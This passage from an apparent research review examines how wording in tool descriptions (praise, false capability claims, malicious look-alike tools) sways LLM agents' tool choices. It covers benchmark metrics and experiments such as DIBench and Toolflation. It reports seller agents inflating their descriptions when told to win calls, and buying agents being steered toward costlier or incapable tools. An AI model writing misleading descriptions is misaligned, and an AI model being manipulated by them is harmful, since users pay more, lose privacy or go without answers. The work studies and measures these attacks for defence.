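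*DIBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate mobile apps, pairs each manipulated case with a clean version. It counts a success only if the agent chooses the target in the manipulated case and not in the clean one. This removes choices that the agent would have made anyway, but it can still count random variation as an effect. If an agent has an independent 30% chance of choosing B in each version, 21% of the pairs (0.3 × 0.7) will count as successes even though the manipulation has no effect. Subtracting the pairs that switch away from the target corrects for this. In the example with A and B, independent choices would give 56% of pairs that switch to B and 6% that switch away, and the difference is the true shift of 50 points.

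| Study | What counts as success | Rate without manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Sneh and colleagues | The target's highest share exceeds its original share | Measured, and subtracted to give the improvement |
| Wang and colleagues | The agent chooses the manipulated server | Assumed to be 16.67%, not subtracted |
| Zhang and colleagues | The attacker achieves a harmful goal | Not measured with a neutral description |
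| Lee and colleagues | The agent calls the malicious tool and sends it data | Measured at 0% in a separate test |
| Dai and colleagues | The agent chooses the malicious tool over the one it imitates | Not measured with a neutral description |
| *ToolFlood* | The agent chooses any of the attacker's tools | No term for it |
| *DIBench* | The agent chooses the target only in the manipulated case | Removed pair by pair |

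### Persuasion and information

Developers also get more calls by writing more informative descriptions, which isn't manipulation. A usage example can help an agent fill in the arguments correctly, and a true statement that the tool is maintained is a reason to expect fewer breakdowns. An unsupported claim that a tool is the best gives the agent no useful information, so the claim can't justify a different choice.

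Faghih and colleagues tested all three kinds of text. With GPT-4.1, adding a usage example to a tool's description gave it 1.13 times as much correct use as its copy. With Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio was 1.60. Neither model's overall correct rate rose, so the examples don't seem to have prevented errors on these simple functions, though they might on harder ones. Adding a claim of active maintenance gave a ratio of 4.28 with GPT-4.1. The two tools were copies, so the claim was equally true or false of both. Nothing shown to GPT-4.1 revealed this, and favouring the tool with the claim would be reasonable in a catalogue where such claims are usually true. The experiment can't show whether GPT-4.1 used the claim as evidence or would have responded to any favourable sentence.

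Wang separated praise from factual claims more carefully, in experiments with a plan fixed in advance. A program confirmed that the praise contained no numbers, units or words about capabilities, and neutral filler kept the descriptions at similar lengths. Praise raised a tool's share by 44 points with GPT-5.4 nano and 43 points with GPT-5.4 mini. The gains were 35 and 31 points on types of task that Wang had set aside for a final check. A checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, raised a tool's share by only 28 points with nano. The results are provisional because people still have to confirm that the praise contains no factual claims.

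In an earlier exploratory test, Wang added invented statistics and endorsements to sales text that was already favourable. Across the models, the tool's share barely changed, falling by 2 points. These agents seem to have given little extra weight to claims that sounded factual, so they weren't treating the descriptions mainly as evidence.

None of these tests shows what happens when a specific claim is false. To test this, a researcher could keep both tools' behaviour fixed and vary only whether one tool's description is true. Suppose tool A forecasts ten days ahead and is described that way, while tool B forecasts only five. The researcher gives B four descriptions of equal length and tests each with two requests.

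| B's description | Request for tomorrow's weather | Request for the weather in eight days |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, with no range given | Reference share | Reference share |
| Empty praise | A shift to B is persuasion, but the user still gets a forecast | A shift to B is persuasion, and the user gets no forecast |
| True claim of five days | The claim gives no reason to switch | The agent should switch to A |
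| False claim of ten days | The claim gives no reason to switch | A shift to B shows that the claim misled the agent |

As with any tool whose description is misleading, calling B counts as the agent's mistake only after the agent has seen B fail. The researcher should therefore continue the test for several requests, with the tools listed in each order, and record how soon the agent stops calling B.

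### When a changed choice harms the user

When tools A and B are equally good, praising B in its description only moves calls from A to B, which hurts A's developer. Wang uses a simple economic model to show that each provider gains by adding praise, whatever the others do. Once they have all added it, their shares of calls are equal again and each has paid for the writing.

If B costs more than A, the same shift costs the user money. Suppose A charges 0.2 cents a call and B charges 1 cent. The 100 requests cost 44 cents before B's rewrite and 84 cents after it, though every answer is still correct. If B collects data that A doesn't need, the user loses privacy as well.

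Praise does the most obvious harm when it leads a model to choose a tool that can't do the job. Wang paired tools that differed in a numerical limit. In one example, the user wanted to email 120 people, and one tool could reach only 3 while the other could reach 500. GPT-5.4 nano chose the capable tool in 84% of trials without praise, but in only 49% when the other tool was praised. When the weaker tool instead covered the wrong region or language, praise never led either model to choose it. A study that tests only interchangeable tools would find that the same praise has a large effect, but it couldn't show which of these differences praise can override.

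In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured redistribution and harm together, using newer models and real tools. They chose ten data tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram, ran every tool on 30 products or accounts, and recorded which of 12 facts it returned. This gave 360 questions for each platform, and showed which tools could answer each one. Two buying agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, chose tools using only the tools' descriptions. Selling agents rewrote the descriptions over 19 rounds. They were instructed to win more calls, and the instructions didn't mention honesty. All ten sellers in each market ran on the same model, which was one of five.

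Tang and colleagues measured the honesty of each seller's claims by comparing them with the sample output the seller had seen, and their accuracy by comparing them with the results of running the tool. A seller that honestly described an unusually good sample would pass the honesty check but could fail the accuracy check.

Under the original descriptions, the most capable Amazon tool received about 63% of the calls. Its share fell to 21% when the sellers ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and to 11% when they ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Although these drops in selection share were similar, they affected the buyers differently. With the DeepSeek sellers, nearly all the lost calls went to other capable tools, and the buyers answered about as many questions as before. With the Gemini sellers, the buyers' success rate on Amazon fell from 88–89% to 29–31%, barely better than the 28% expected from random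 choice. The descriptions had become so similar that the buyers picked the first-listed tool for most questions.

Some of the self-promotion gave buyers useful information. In 11 of the 16 markets where the sellers ran on a model other than Gemini, the buyers ended with a higher success rate than they started with. Descriptions that listed more of the facts a tool returned helped them identify the capable tools. In a shorter test, the Gemini sellers exaggerated only mildly when their instructions included an added sentence asking them to claim only what their tool returned.

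Averages over buyers can hide large differences. With sellers running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable Amazon tool ended with an average of 49% of calls, but it received 90% of Claude Code's calls and only 8% of Codex's. A provider that sold mainly to Codex users would have lost nearly all its business, while one that sold to Claude Code users would have gained.

The experiment recorded each buyer's first call and then ended the session, so a buyer could not notice that the answer was missing and try another tool. In real use, an agent could often recover by making extra calls. The fall to around 30% therefore measures the damage to first choices, and the damage to finished tasks would probably be smaller.
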